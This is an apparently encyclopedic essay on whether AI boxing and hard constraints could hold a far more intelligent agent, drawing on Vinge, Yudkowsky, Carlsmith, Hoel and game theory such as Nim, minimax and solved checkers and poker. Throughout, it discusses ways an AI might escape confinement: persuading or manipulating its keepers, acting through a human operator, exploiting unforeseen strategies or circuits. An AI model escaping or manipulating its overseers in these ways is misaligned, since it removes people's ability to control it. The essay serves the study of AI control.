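# Whether hard constraints can bind a far more intelligent agent

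## What the dispute is about

AI boxing is the practice of restricting what an artificial intelligence can reach, send or do, so that it cannot cause harm whatever its goals are. The box may be a room with no network cable, or software with a handful of possible outputs. *AI boxing*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, classes boxing as a "capability control method", in which builders construct a powerful system's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside world. Boxing is attractive because it offers safety even if nobody can be sure what a very intelligent system's goals are.

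On LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, the entry *AI Boxing* reports the common opinion that boxing is unlikely to confine an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system competent at most kinds of task) for long, since the system might persuade someone to free it. Boxing pessimism is the more general view that no box people can build would hold an agent far more intelligent than they are.

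The dispute is mostly about boxes that let some output through. Almost every proposal allows this, because a system that can send nothing out is useless to its owners. The usual compromise is an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways of controlling such a system and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow design.

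### What makes a constraint hard

A hard constraint is a limit that holds whatever the agent wants or thinks. For example, a computer with no connection to any network cannot send an email. By contrast, a rule that developers train a system to follow works through the system's own dispositions, so it protects people only if training produced the intended disposition, and only while that disposition still governs what the system does. Under human supervision, someone reads the outputs, approves or refuses requests, and can switch the machine off, but this helps only so far as that person notices what is wrong and acts on it.

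*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes similar distinctions. Carlsmith separates a system's internal properties, meaning its objectives and capabilities, from its external circumstances, which he divides into options and incentives. Controlling options means controlling what the system could do in its situation "even if it tried". His examples are a computer without internet access, which rules out certain kinds of hacking, and a factory robot that cannot reach the world outside the factory. Hard constraints belong in this category. Controlling incentives means controlling which of the available options are worth choosing. An AI that expects to be caught and punished for lying may tell the truth, but it could still lie.

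Carlsmith also gives the example of an employer who hires a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and relies on the law and Bob's reputation to make theft unattractive. This is enough with most contractors. But if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account anyway, and the employer might not find out. The employer would have been wrong to think the account was out of Bob's reach, because withholding access would only have stopped a less capable Bob.

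By the definition used here, a limit of that kind was never a hard constraint. The drawback of such a strict definition is that nobody can make a limit hard just by intending it to be. Whether a limit is hard is a separate question from whether its builders thought it was, and is much harder to answer.

Real boxes tend to mix the kinds of control. The LessWrong entry lists two challenges in building one: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out. Persuasion is a danger only when a box has a keeper who can let the AI out, and such a box is no stronger than the keeper's judgement. A missing cable has no keeper in the same sense, although someone could usually be talked into plugging one in. So an argument about how persuasive an AI might become counts mainly against supervision, and against a hard constraint only where people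 can lift it.

### Affordances, and what "far more intelligent" means

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal. Writers on AI have borrowed it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. Here, an affordance is an action that the agent's situation makes available to it.

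In the playbook's email example, a system may be able to write a persuasive message and address it properly, but it cannot email anyone without the infrastructure to send and receive mail. The ability to create cloud accounts is a more worrying affordance, because a system that has it can allocate computing resources to itself. When a task requires an affordance, operators can still restrict its use through permissions, for example by letting the system write only to addresses on a short list. Whether that permission is a hard constraint depends on how they enforce it. A mail server that rejects every other address limits what the system can do, provided the system cannot alter the server. An instruction to keep to the list works only if the system chooses to follow it.

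Designers of everyday objects often use "affordance" for an action that a user can readily perceive, such as pulling a handle. Here it means any action that an agent's situation permits, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Builders' lists of affordances may therefore be incomplete. One reason to expect omissions, given in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that every computer sits inside "the extremely complicated real world" however simple its task.

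"Far more intelligent" here means that an agent is much better at finding, among the actions available to it, those that reach its goal. It does not mean that the agent starts with more knowledge or has more machines, money or allies, though these advantages might well accompany intelligence in practice. One reader of an essay on handicap chess by the blogger titotal objected that an AI which has taken in most of the world's information is more knowledgeable as well as more intelligent, and that this knowledge is a large advantage of its own. That may be true, but it is better to count knowledge separately, because defining intelligence to include knowledge and equipment would settle much of the dispute in advance.

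Chess shows intelligence in this narrow sense almost by itself. Both players see the whole board, know all the rules, and start with the same pieces, so the stronger player's advantage is in finding better moves. Arbital's entry uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to point out that anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot foresee in detail what a much stronger one will do, but may be quite sure who will win.

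A more intelligent agent may discover an available action that nobody else had thought of, and may use one action to make others available, but it cannot perform an action that is unavailable. Both camps can accept this, though they disagree about how reassuring it is.

### Lost in theory and lost in practice

A chess position is theoretically lost for a player when nothing they do can save it against correct replies. The simplest example is an ending in which one side has only a king and the other has a king and a queen. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it has no escape. If the side with the queen moves first, it can force checkmate in at most ten moves from any starting arrangement. Even a much stronger player with the lone king would lose to correct play, because there is a winning reply to every move the king could make. titotal, in *When do "brains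 beat brawn" in Chess?*, treats it as obvious that an amateur would beat even Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, if the program had only its king.

The condition "if the opponent answers correctly" matters because a lone king can draw if the opponent makes a mistake, although it can never give checkmate and so can never win. If the player with the queen leaves the enemy king with no legal move while not attacking it, the game is a draw by stalemate. The game is also a draw if that player lets the king capture the queen. Beginners make both mistakes. For someone who would count a draw as a success, it may therefore be worth playing on against a beginner, even though the position is theoretically lost.

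A position is practically lost when a player cannot expect to succeed against their actual opponent, allowing for mistakes. A practical loss therefore depends on the position and both players, whereas a theoretical loss depends only on the position. In some chess endings, the theoretical result and the likely result can differ greatly. A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king in at most 33 moves, except in a few positions where the lone king attacks both pieces at once, but a few errors can turn the win into a draw. A queen beats a rook in all but rare positions, but people find the win hard to achieve against precise defence.

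A position can also be lost in practice without having been proven lost in theory. An amateur who plays Stockfish from the standard starting position is almost certain to lose, even though chess is unsolved, meaning that nobody has worked out its result under perfect play.

The usual measure of how far apart two players stand is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. What counts is the difference between two ratings, which gives an expected score: the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older note from the international chess federation, gives a formula that closely approximates the federation's official tables. If D is the number of points by which one player's rating exceeds the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

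P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so P = 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws, since the rating does not distinguish between them. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

titotal estimates their own Elo rating at about 1100, and gives 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. The 2449-point gap between titotal and Stockfish gives titotal an expected score of roughly one point in 1.3 million games. titotal presents this figure as a chance of victory and warns that such estimates are crude when the difference in skill is very large.

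The warning is fair. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) give the higher-rated player a scoring probability of 0.92 for a gap of 392 to 411 points, slightly more than the formula does. They give 1.0 for any gap above 735, but this is due to rounding and doesn't mean an upset is impossible. Actual results differ further. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) refers to an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014, in which the outcomes did not follow the probabilities in FIDE's table. FIDE has since compressed its whole rating scale.

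Even a perfectly accurate chess rating would not show which positions are theoretically lost. It summarises how players have done against each other in ordinary games, which begin level, so it bears on what is practically lost from a level start. A player with a lone king against a king and queen is in a theoretically lost position, whether rated 1100 or 3549.

### The question in two parts

The dispute repeatedly compares the AI to the stronger player in a game, and the box that confines it to the position its keepers have put it in. This comparison divides the question of whether hard constraints can bind a far more intelligent agent into two questions.

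1. Do constraints exist that no intelligence could overcome?
2. Could people know that they had built one?

The first part asks whether there are situations in which every action available to an agent fails, however well the agent chooses. The second part is about the builders and their evidence. It arises only if the answer to the first is yes, and even then it stays open, because a box might hold without anyone being able to tell, and a box that everyone trusts might have the same defect as the precautions against Bob. Someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system needs a yes to both. The "people" in the question may have help, since, as Carlsmith points out, control over a system's options could draw on other AI systems as well as on human abilities.

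A pessimist about boxing can argue either that no unbeatable constraints exist or that they exist but people could not identify one. On the first view, every box would fail against a sufficiently intelligent agent. On the second, nobody should rely on a box, though some might hold by luck.

Most of the debate consists of three replies to the pessimist and one counter-reply. One reply is that some positions are lost however skilled the player, with chess as the leading example. Another is that intelligence is not omnipotence, because an agent also needs other things to succeed. Both answer the first part of the pessimist's argument. A third reply, that an agent with few enough possible actions has no winning move, addresses both parts, since a small enough set of actions may contain nothing that works and people might be able to check it. The counter-reply is that people cannot tell which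 positions are really lost, especially in a rich domain, which is one too large for them to search and whose known rules do not let them easily rule outcomes out. A pessimist who makes this counter-reply can give up the first part of the argument entirely but still needs the second part to be true.

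## The case that no box built by people would hold

### Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued as early as 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that confining a greater-than-human intelligence is "intrinsically impractical". He expected people to create such an intelligence within thirty years. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who also expected such minds soon but argued that people could keep them within rules or physical confinement, examine their results, and use those results safely.

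Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner locked in a house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years, as the prisoner experiences them, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but even three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

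This prisoner thinks faster than its keepers but is no cleverer, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. He doubts that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably not reach any human insight. If a weakly superhuman mind can get out of the house, a strongly superhuman one should be able to escape more easily.

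Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving "helpful advice", which assumes that the masters ask for its ideas and act on them. Another edition of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, mentions only "a way to escape". Vinge doesn't specify how limited the data connection is. If it carried only yes-or-no answers to questions the masters had chosen, the prisoner could still answer only yes or no after 57,000 years of thought. The thought experiment is therefore much more persuasive about a prisoner whose masters want its inventions than about one who can barely communicate.

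Drexler also proposed building rules into the machine's mind. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. That is a reason to expect people not to use strict rules, but it leaves open whether the rules would work.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't depend on speed, starts from the point that nobody who plays chess worse than Deep Blue can predict its exact moves. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after Vernor Vinge.

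In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the idea into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy means to rule out only precise and consistent prediction, and he accepts that people may still forecast better than chance. The proof also works only if the person can predict the system's decisions in general. Someone who can predict a superintelligence's moves in one very simple game isn't necessarily as smart as it is, so the proof doesn't show that people couldn't foresee what it could do in a small enough box.

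People may still be able to predict the result, as they can predict that a much stronger chess player will win. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's contributors, who say that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. They call this "Vingean uncertainty."

A pessimist who is asked exactly how the AI would get out can answer that, if the AI is far better than people at finding ways out, people should expect to be unable to name the one it would use. By the same reasoning, a keeper who has looked for a way out and found none has learned little about whether one exists. Sceptical theists argue similarly that failing to see God's reason for permitting an evil is poor evidence that God has no reason.

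However, we expect the stronger chess player to win because we have a long record of games in which both players started level. Nobody has a comparable record for boxes and superintelligences, and a box is meant to put the superintelligence at a disadvantage. Vingean unpredictability explains why the keepers couldn't identify a winning move if one existed, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that one exists.

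### Options that people have not considered

A better searcher's chance of finding something new depends on how much there is to find, and Yudkowsky thinks there is a great deal in most domains that matter. These domains are rich, meaning that people can neither search for all the best strategies nor easily rule outcomes out.

Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because it is small enough to search. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, which a computer can check almost instantly, and a child can learn enough to avoid losing. But even an enormous domain may not be rich if people know its rules well enough. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital about chemistry. Nobody could list all the procedures a chemist might try, but the rules of chemistry are known so precisely that people can be confident even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive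 reagents.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This is usually because it is more intelligent than they are, but Arbital notes that a program could be less competent than a person overall and still surprise people by searching a part of the domain that they find difficult. The entry explains most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way, so the anecdotes are good evidence that people overlook options but weaker evidence about what happens when an agent is far more intelligent than people.

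Yudkowsky applies the point to supervision in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argues that a powerful AI considers possibilities its operators don't, and that its outputs pass through a huge, only partly understood world before they have their real consequences. He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether those consequences will be good. He adds that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

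Yudkowsky's last claim is doubtful as a general rule, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. An ordinary chess player can confirm a forced checkmate that only a master would have spotted, since everything relevant is on the board. The claim is much more plausible for plans whose effects spread into biology, markets or human behaviour, where an inspector cannot follow every consequence.

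### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

A keeper who merely failed to anticipate the AI's strategies could still read whatever it produced and reject anything dangerous. The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that some strategies would get past even a keeper who did this.

Arbital illustrates this with someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person could understand the idea of running cold river water over surfaces indoors, even if somebody else had to suggest it. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, so a pump can collect heat indoors and release it outdoors. Someone who didn't know this could study an accurate sketch of the machine and see no reason to expect cold air.

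Strong cognitive uncontainability is an agent's ability to win by strategies like this one, which people would not recognise as winning even if shown them in advance. The eleventh-century observer may be just as clever as the engineer, but lacks facts that no amount of care or patience can replace. If an AI were strongly uncontainable, a person who read every output before releasing it could still approve the one that defeats the box.

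Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the human mind is the domain to worry about. People understand their own brains poorly, and brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania. If a superintelligence manipulated its operators by exploiting such effects, they might see its whole strategy and still not understand why it worked. He concludes that human operators "are not secure systems". This is a stronger objection to human supervision than to limits that no operator can lift.

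Yampolskiy reproduces Arbital's arguments on both sides of how likely such strategies are to exist in a given case. One argument in favour is that a domain may be complicated and partly unknown, as human psychology is, and that people may have a history of discovering surprising ways to exploit it. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both belonged to the same species, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe.

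However, some domains are well understood, as the lead and gold example shows. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations, is also weak evidence against this case. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be harder to explain, which is a reason to doubt that even the most capable agents could find a way to do it.

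The historical argument is good evidence that people don't know everything that would be useful to a very capable agent. It is weaker evidence that no box would hold, because people in the twentieth century had mines, factories and laboratories, which people in the tenth century could not take away. The air conditioner example shows that unrecognisable solutions exist, but not that every situation contains one.

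### The tic-tac-toe concession

Yudkowsky accepts that in at least one situation, a more intelligent agent would have no way to win. According to Arbital, even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because humans can play the game perfectly too. This applies to tic-tac-toe as a formal game, where nothing outside the board can affect the result. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says more cautiously that "maybe" a superintelligence couldn't defeat a human in such a simple domain.

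If we concede that every agent can be contained in formal tic-tac-toe, then whether an agent can be contained depends on the domain as well as the agent. We therefore can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it would escape every box. The pessimist must also assume that every box worth building puts the agent in a rich domain.

The fullest defence of that premise is *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They agree that it is not hard to stop an AI from affecting the world, since developers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. They argue that such an AI would be safe but useless, because people want a superintelligence to do things no human could, such as curing cancer or inventing new technology, and asking it for an invention already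 gives it a very wide channel of influence.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that may speak to only one person, Alice. If Alice is to build something that no human could have designed, she will almost certainly have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. At that point, the AI can act in the physical world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulation. They think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but in their example Alice is a danger even if nobody deceives her about her role, because her employers want her to follow the AI's designs.

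On manipulation, Yudkowsky mentions in the same answer that he once played an AI in a private chat and persuaded the other person to let him out, winning a $20 bet. An EA Forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, notes that the human gatekeeper won some of these role-played games. The games show that some people will open a box when another human argues with them, but the games cannot test a box that nobody in the conversation can open.

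The argument about Alice is stronger, but its reach depends on what counts as useful. It applies to anyone who wants a revolutionary machine built to plans they can't follow, and has much less force against someone who wants a modest result that people can check. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky replies to such modest proposals that a weak, safe system won't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous one soon afterwards. He may be right, and that would be a serious objection to boxing as a plan for saving the world, but a box used only for modest results could still hold.

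In another of the book's online answers, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that superintelligences could have limitations. They note that human intelligence has many too, yet it put people on the moon and far exceeds that of chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humanity. So knowing that an AI has some limits doesn't help its keeper unless those limits prevent the actions it would need to take to get out. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, since chimpanzees never had the chance to decide what humans could reach.

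### "It will get out" and "nobody can be sure it won't"

Pessimists make two claims that are easily confused. The strong claim is that the agent will get out, and the weak claim is that nobody can be confident it will not. If a single box held a far more intelligent agent that was determined to leave, that would count heavily against the strong claim, and would refute it if the claim covered every box. The weak claim could still be true, because the box might have held by luck.

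The weak claim is true if people are bad at telling whether a winning move exists, which cognitive uncontainability implies. The strong claim requires that a winning move exists in the box people actually build, and that the agent finds it.

Vinge has "little doubt" that the prisoner in the house would find a way to freedom, and he offers this as a reason to reject confinement generally. Yudkowsky is similarly confident in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs". He adds that a sufficiently powerful system with any "medium-bandwidth" channel of influence (one that carries a moderate amount of information) would not find it difficult to acquire overwhelming capabilities. Elsewhere in the list he says, a little more carefully, that producing outputs for humans to look at is "probably sufficient" for a much smarter AGI to get past them.

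Yudkowsky's strong claim is a forecast about what people will manage in practice. He says at the start of his list that none of it concerns what is impossible in principle. He argues that people must succeed on the first attempt that matters, without the decades of failed experiments that science normally allows. A proof that some ideal box would hold therefore doesn't answer him unless people could build that box correctly before they needed it.

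Arbital's entry on uncontainability supports only the weak claim. It describes how an agent could win in a way people didn't foresee, but doesn't argue that the agent would win from every position. Yampolskiy also makes the weak claim. He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

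Yudkowsky and Soares make both claims in the material accompanying their book. When they write about Alice, they say that people who let an AI affect the world in order to use it lose the safety. This is close to the strong claim, but it covers only useful boxes. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, they merely call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". Someone could accept that description and still think that a particular box would probably hold. The weak claim then becomes a question of how confident people could reasonably be in the box, and how much confidence they should require before switching the system on.

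## The reply that some positions are lost whatever the player's skill

Anyone who predicts that a far more intelligent agent will escape every constraint assumes that escape is always possible. In many games, the equivalent assumption that every position can be won is provably false, because in some positions the player to move cannot win, however skilled they are. Game theory, the mathematical study of contests, explains why such positions exist and what conditions a contest must meet to contain them.

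### Zermelo's theorem

In a short 1913 paper on chess, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a position could be defined objectively, without "subjective-psychological notions" such as that of a perfect player. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translate the paper and argue that most modern accounts misstate it to some degree. The statement now called Zermelo's theorem is closest to one that the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave in 1928–29.

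The theorem covers games with a finite number of positions in which two players with strictly opposed interests take turns, chance plays no part, and both players can see everything that has happened. In every position of such a game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A player can force a win if they have a way to win whatever the opponent does.

The usual proof today uses backward induction, although Zermelo argued differently. It starts from the positions where the game is over and its rules give the result, then works back one move at a time using three rules.

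- A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
- Otherwise it is drawn.

Each position's label depends only on the labels of positions nearer the end of the game, so if the game must finish, the procedure labels every position. Zermelo also allowed for games that go on forever, which he counted as draws.

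The second rule is the one that matters for boxing. Nobody can correctly call a position lost without accounting for every legal move, including absurd-looking moves that no human would think to try. So a stronger player cannot find a better move that the analysis missed.

### Nim with piles of one, two and three

Nim is small enough to work through completely. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901) named the game in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* and showed how to tell who wins from any position.

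His method is to write the size of each pile in binary and add up each column. Here are the sums for piles of 1, 2 and 3.

| Pile | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

Both totals are even. Bouton calls this a "safe combination" for the player who has just left it, so the player who must now move is in a lost position. The American Mathematical Society's *Solving Nim* presents the same rule as addition without carrying, so that two 1s make 0 and the binary sum of these three piles is 00.

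The player to move has only six options, and there is a winning reply to each.

| First player's move | Piles left | Winning reply | Piles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pile of 1 | 0, 2, 3 | Take 1 from the pile of 3 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Take 1 from the pile of 2 | 1, 1, 3 | Take the whole pile of 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Take the whole pile of 2 | 1, 0, 3 | Take 2 from the pile of 3 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Take 1 from the pile of 3 | 1, 2, 2 | Take the pile of 1 | 0, 2, 2 |
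| Take 2 from the pile of 3 | 1, 2, 1 | Take the whole pile of 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Take the whole pile of 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Take 1 from the pile of 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

Every reply leaves two equal piles. From then on, the second player takes from one pile as many counters as the first player took from the other, so the first player can never take the last counter.

The same method works for piles of any size. Any move changes the binary digits of exactly one pile, so if every column total is even, the move makes at least one total odd. If some total is odd, the player to move can find the leftmost odd column, choose a pile with a 1 in it, change that 1 to 0, and set the digits to its right so that every total is even. This makes the pile smaller, so the move is legal. An empty table has even totals, so the player who keeps leaving even totals takes the last counter.

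A superintelligence that had to move in Nim from heaps of 1, 2 and 3 would have the same six moves as anyone else, even if it thought for the 57,000 years that Vinge's prisoner had. The second player has a winning reply to each move, so even a far less intelligent opponent can win without predicting which one the superintelligence will choose.

Lost positions may still be uncommon. Bouton lists 35 safe combinations of three unequal piles with fewer than 16 counters each, out of 455 possible combinations, so only one of these starting positions in 13 is lost for the first player. Someone who wants to put an opponent in a lost position should therefore choose it deliberately rather than at random.

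The winning replies also depend on what counts as winning. Bouton considers a version in which whoever takes the last counter loses. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are still lost for the player to move, but if the first player leaves 1, 1 and 3, the second player must leave three piles of 1, not the two that would win the ordinary game. A defender who was wrong about the objective would make the wrong reply and could lose.

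### Chance and hidden information

Zermelo's theorem does not cover games with dice, hidden cards or simultaneous moves. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with these in 1928, when he proved the minimax theorem. It applies to finite games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and it lets players choose their moves at random. If p and q are the two players' strategies, and E(p, q) is the first player's average winnings, then

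max_p min_q E(p, q) = min_q max_p E(p, q) = v.

The left-hand side is the most the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the strategy p and responds as well as possible. The middle expression is the lowest average to which the opponent can hold the first player. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal, and their common value v is called the value of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against rock, a player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 ties with rock, wins with paper and loses with scissors, each a third of the time. The average is (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 0. It is the same against paper and scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three, so even an opponent who had studied this player for years would average exactly zero.

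This works only if the choices really are random and the opponent cannot see them early. People who try to choose at random in their heads may fall into patterns that a good predictor could exploit, so rolling a die out of sight would be safer.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one in Nim, since the opponent still wins a third of the rounds. Breaking even on average is acceptable when playing many rounds for small stakes, but not when a single loss would be a catastrophe. To contain a dangerous agent, its keeper would need a game in which the agent's best chance of winning is close to zero.

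### Checkers and poker

Researchers have proved results of this kind for games much too large to work through by hand. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers is solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Schaeffer and colleagues used backward induction to find the result of every checkers position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions whose results they knew. They did not have to examine every position, because a player needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. This gave them an explicit strategy, for either colour, that never loses. Marion Tinsley, whom they call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. If the proof is right,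 even an opponent far better than Tinsley could not beat this strategy.

Poker adds chance and hidden cards. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported that they had "essentially" solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states, but players face 3.19 × 10^14 distinct decisions, because they can't see the opponent's cards and so often can't tell one state from another.

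"Essentially" here means that, against the opponent best able to exploit it, their strategy falls short of the game's value by an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. In the extended version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues imagine such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those roughly 61 million hands, the strategy would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead.

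They also proved that the dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Players take turns dealing in real matches, but one who never dealt would lose about that much per hand on average to a perfect opponent, and no amount of skill could prevent it. That player could still win any particular hand.

A guarantee against every opponent is much stronger than a good record against past opponents. Bowling and colleagues tested older poker programs against their own. One from 2009 lost to theirs by only about 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but an opponent designed to exploit its weaknesses could have won 441 thousandths per hand from it. A box that has held every system so far could have a similar weakness that only a more capable system would find.

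### Hoel's no-win scenario

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel applies the idea of a lost position to superintelligence in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He doubts that general superintelligence is a coherent idea, but for the sake of argument he grants one that is a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. He still wouldn't worry, because he thinks the worry treats the superintelligence like Doctor Who, a television protagonist who can always think of a way out because the writers have provided one. Hoel prefers the analogy of the Kobayashi Maru, a Star Trek exercise that trainee officers cannot win.

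Hoel's first example is a game of chess in which the superintelligence has only its king and pawns. He says he is not well practised at chess but thinks he could easily beat it. His second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He accepts that a superintelligence would win from an equal start, but thinks great human players could probably beat it consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. In his view, intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because chaos makes prediction harder and numbers, positions and resources matter more.

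Hoel imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must conquer every nation on Earth without dying. He claims that "there's no way to consistently win". He compares the agent to a StarCraft player who starts with a single drone while the opponent's bases cover the whole map.

Zermelo's theorem applies fully to the chess example, but it only guarantees that the position has a definite result. Nobody has calculated that result, since complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with very few pieces. Hoel is relying on ordinary chess judgement and is almost certainly right. StarCraft hides much of the map, and both players act at once, so we need the minimax theorem instead. If we treat the game as finite, it has a value from each starting position, but the theorem doesn't give the length of delay that would decide the game, so Hoel's 30 seconds is an estimate.

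The theorem gives even less support to Hoel's claim about conquering the world. Humanity is not a single player whose interests are strictly opposed to the agent's, since some people might work with it, and nobody can list the legal moves. One reader also pointed out that Hoel's claim depends heavily on the word "consistently". An agent that succeeded one time in twenty would not win consistently, but it would still succeed far too often for everyone else.

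Another reader thought it more likely that people would gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could not manage without them. If so, the contest would not begin with one drone against a full map, and people might be the ones in the no-win scenario. Zermelo's theorem allows for either side to be in a lost position.

Hoel also asks how an agent could conquer the world when it cannot predict next week's weather. A comment on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people handle the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it remains controllable. This is a good reply, and the Nim example supports it, because the second player wins by having an answer to every move, without predicting any of them. An attacker with enough resources might not need predictions either.

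Hoel is right that some starting positions are so bad that no amount of intelligence can win from them. His claim that a lone agent facing humanity is in such a position may well be true, but it rests on his judgement about armies, resources and chaos, and game theory does little to support it.

### Whether the game is closed

A result like the one for Nim applies to a real box only if the defender actually makes the correct replies and the game is closed. A game is closed if we know all the legal moves and nothing outside them can affect the result.

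A small change to Nim shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the player to move from 1, 2 and 3 may also pass, once. That player can now force a win by passing, because the opponent must then move from the same lost position. But not every extra option would help. If the first player could instead take one counter from all three piles at once, this would leave 0, 1 and 2, and the opponent would win by reducing the 2 to 1. An option the builders overlooked may change the outcome or make no difference, and they cannot work out which without knowing what it is.

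Yudkowsky argues that real games are almost never closed. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that have little or nothing to do with good chess. A player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, or could annoy, bribe, drug or shoot the opponent. The player could also switch the pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A machine might misuse badly designed circuits to reach the internet and build a smarter agent there. The last item on the list is to achieve the purpose of winning by some other route.

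The same point applies to Hoel's favourite example, the Kobayashi Maru. In the Star Trek film that introduced the exercise, Captain Kirk is the only cadet who ever beat it, and he did so by secretly reprogramming the simulator.

A companion entry, *Rich domain*, arranges domains on a spectrum that begins with logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and logical Go, where only the formal moves exist. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after all three, even though Go is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe. If this order is right, a game's surroundings can matter more than its difficulty.

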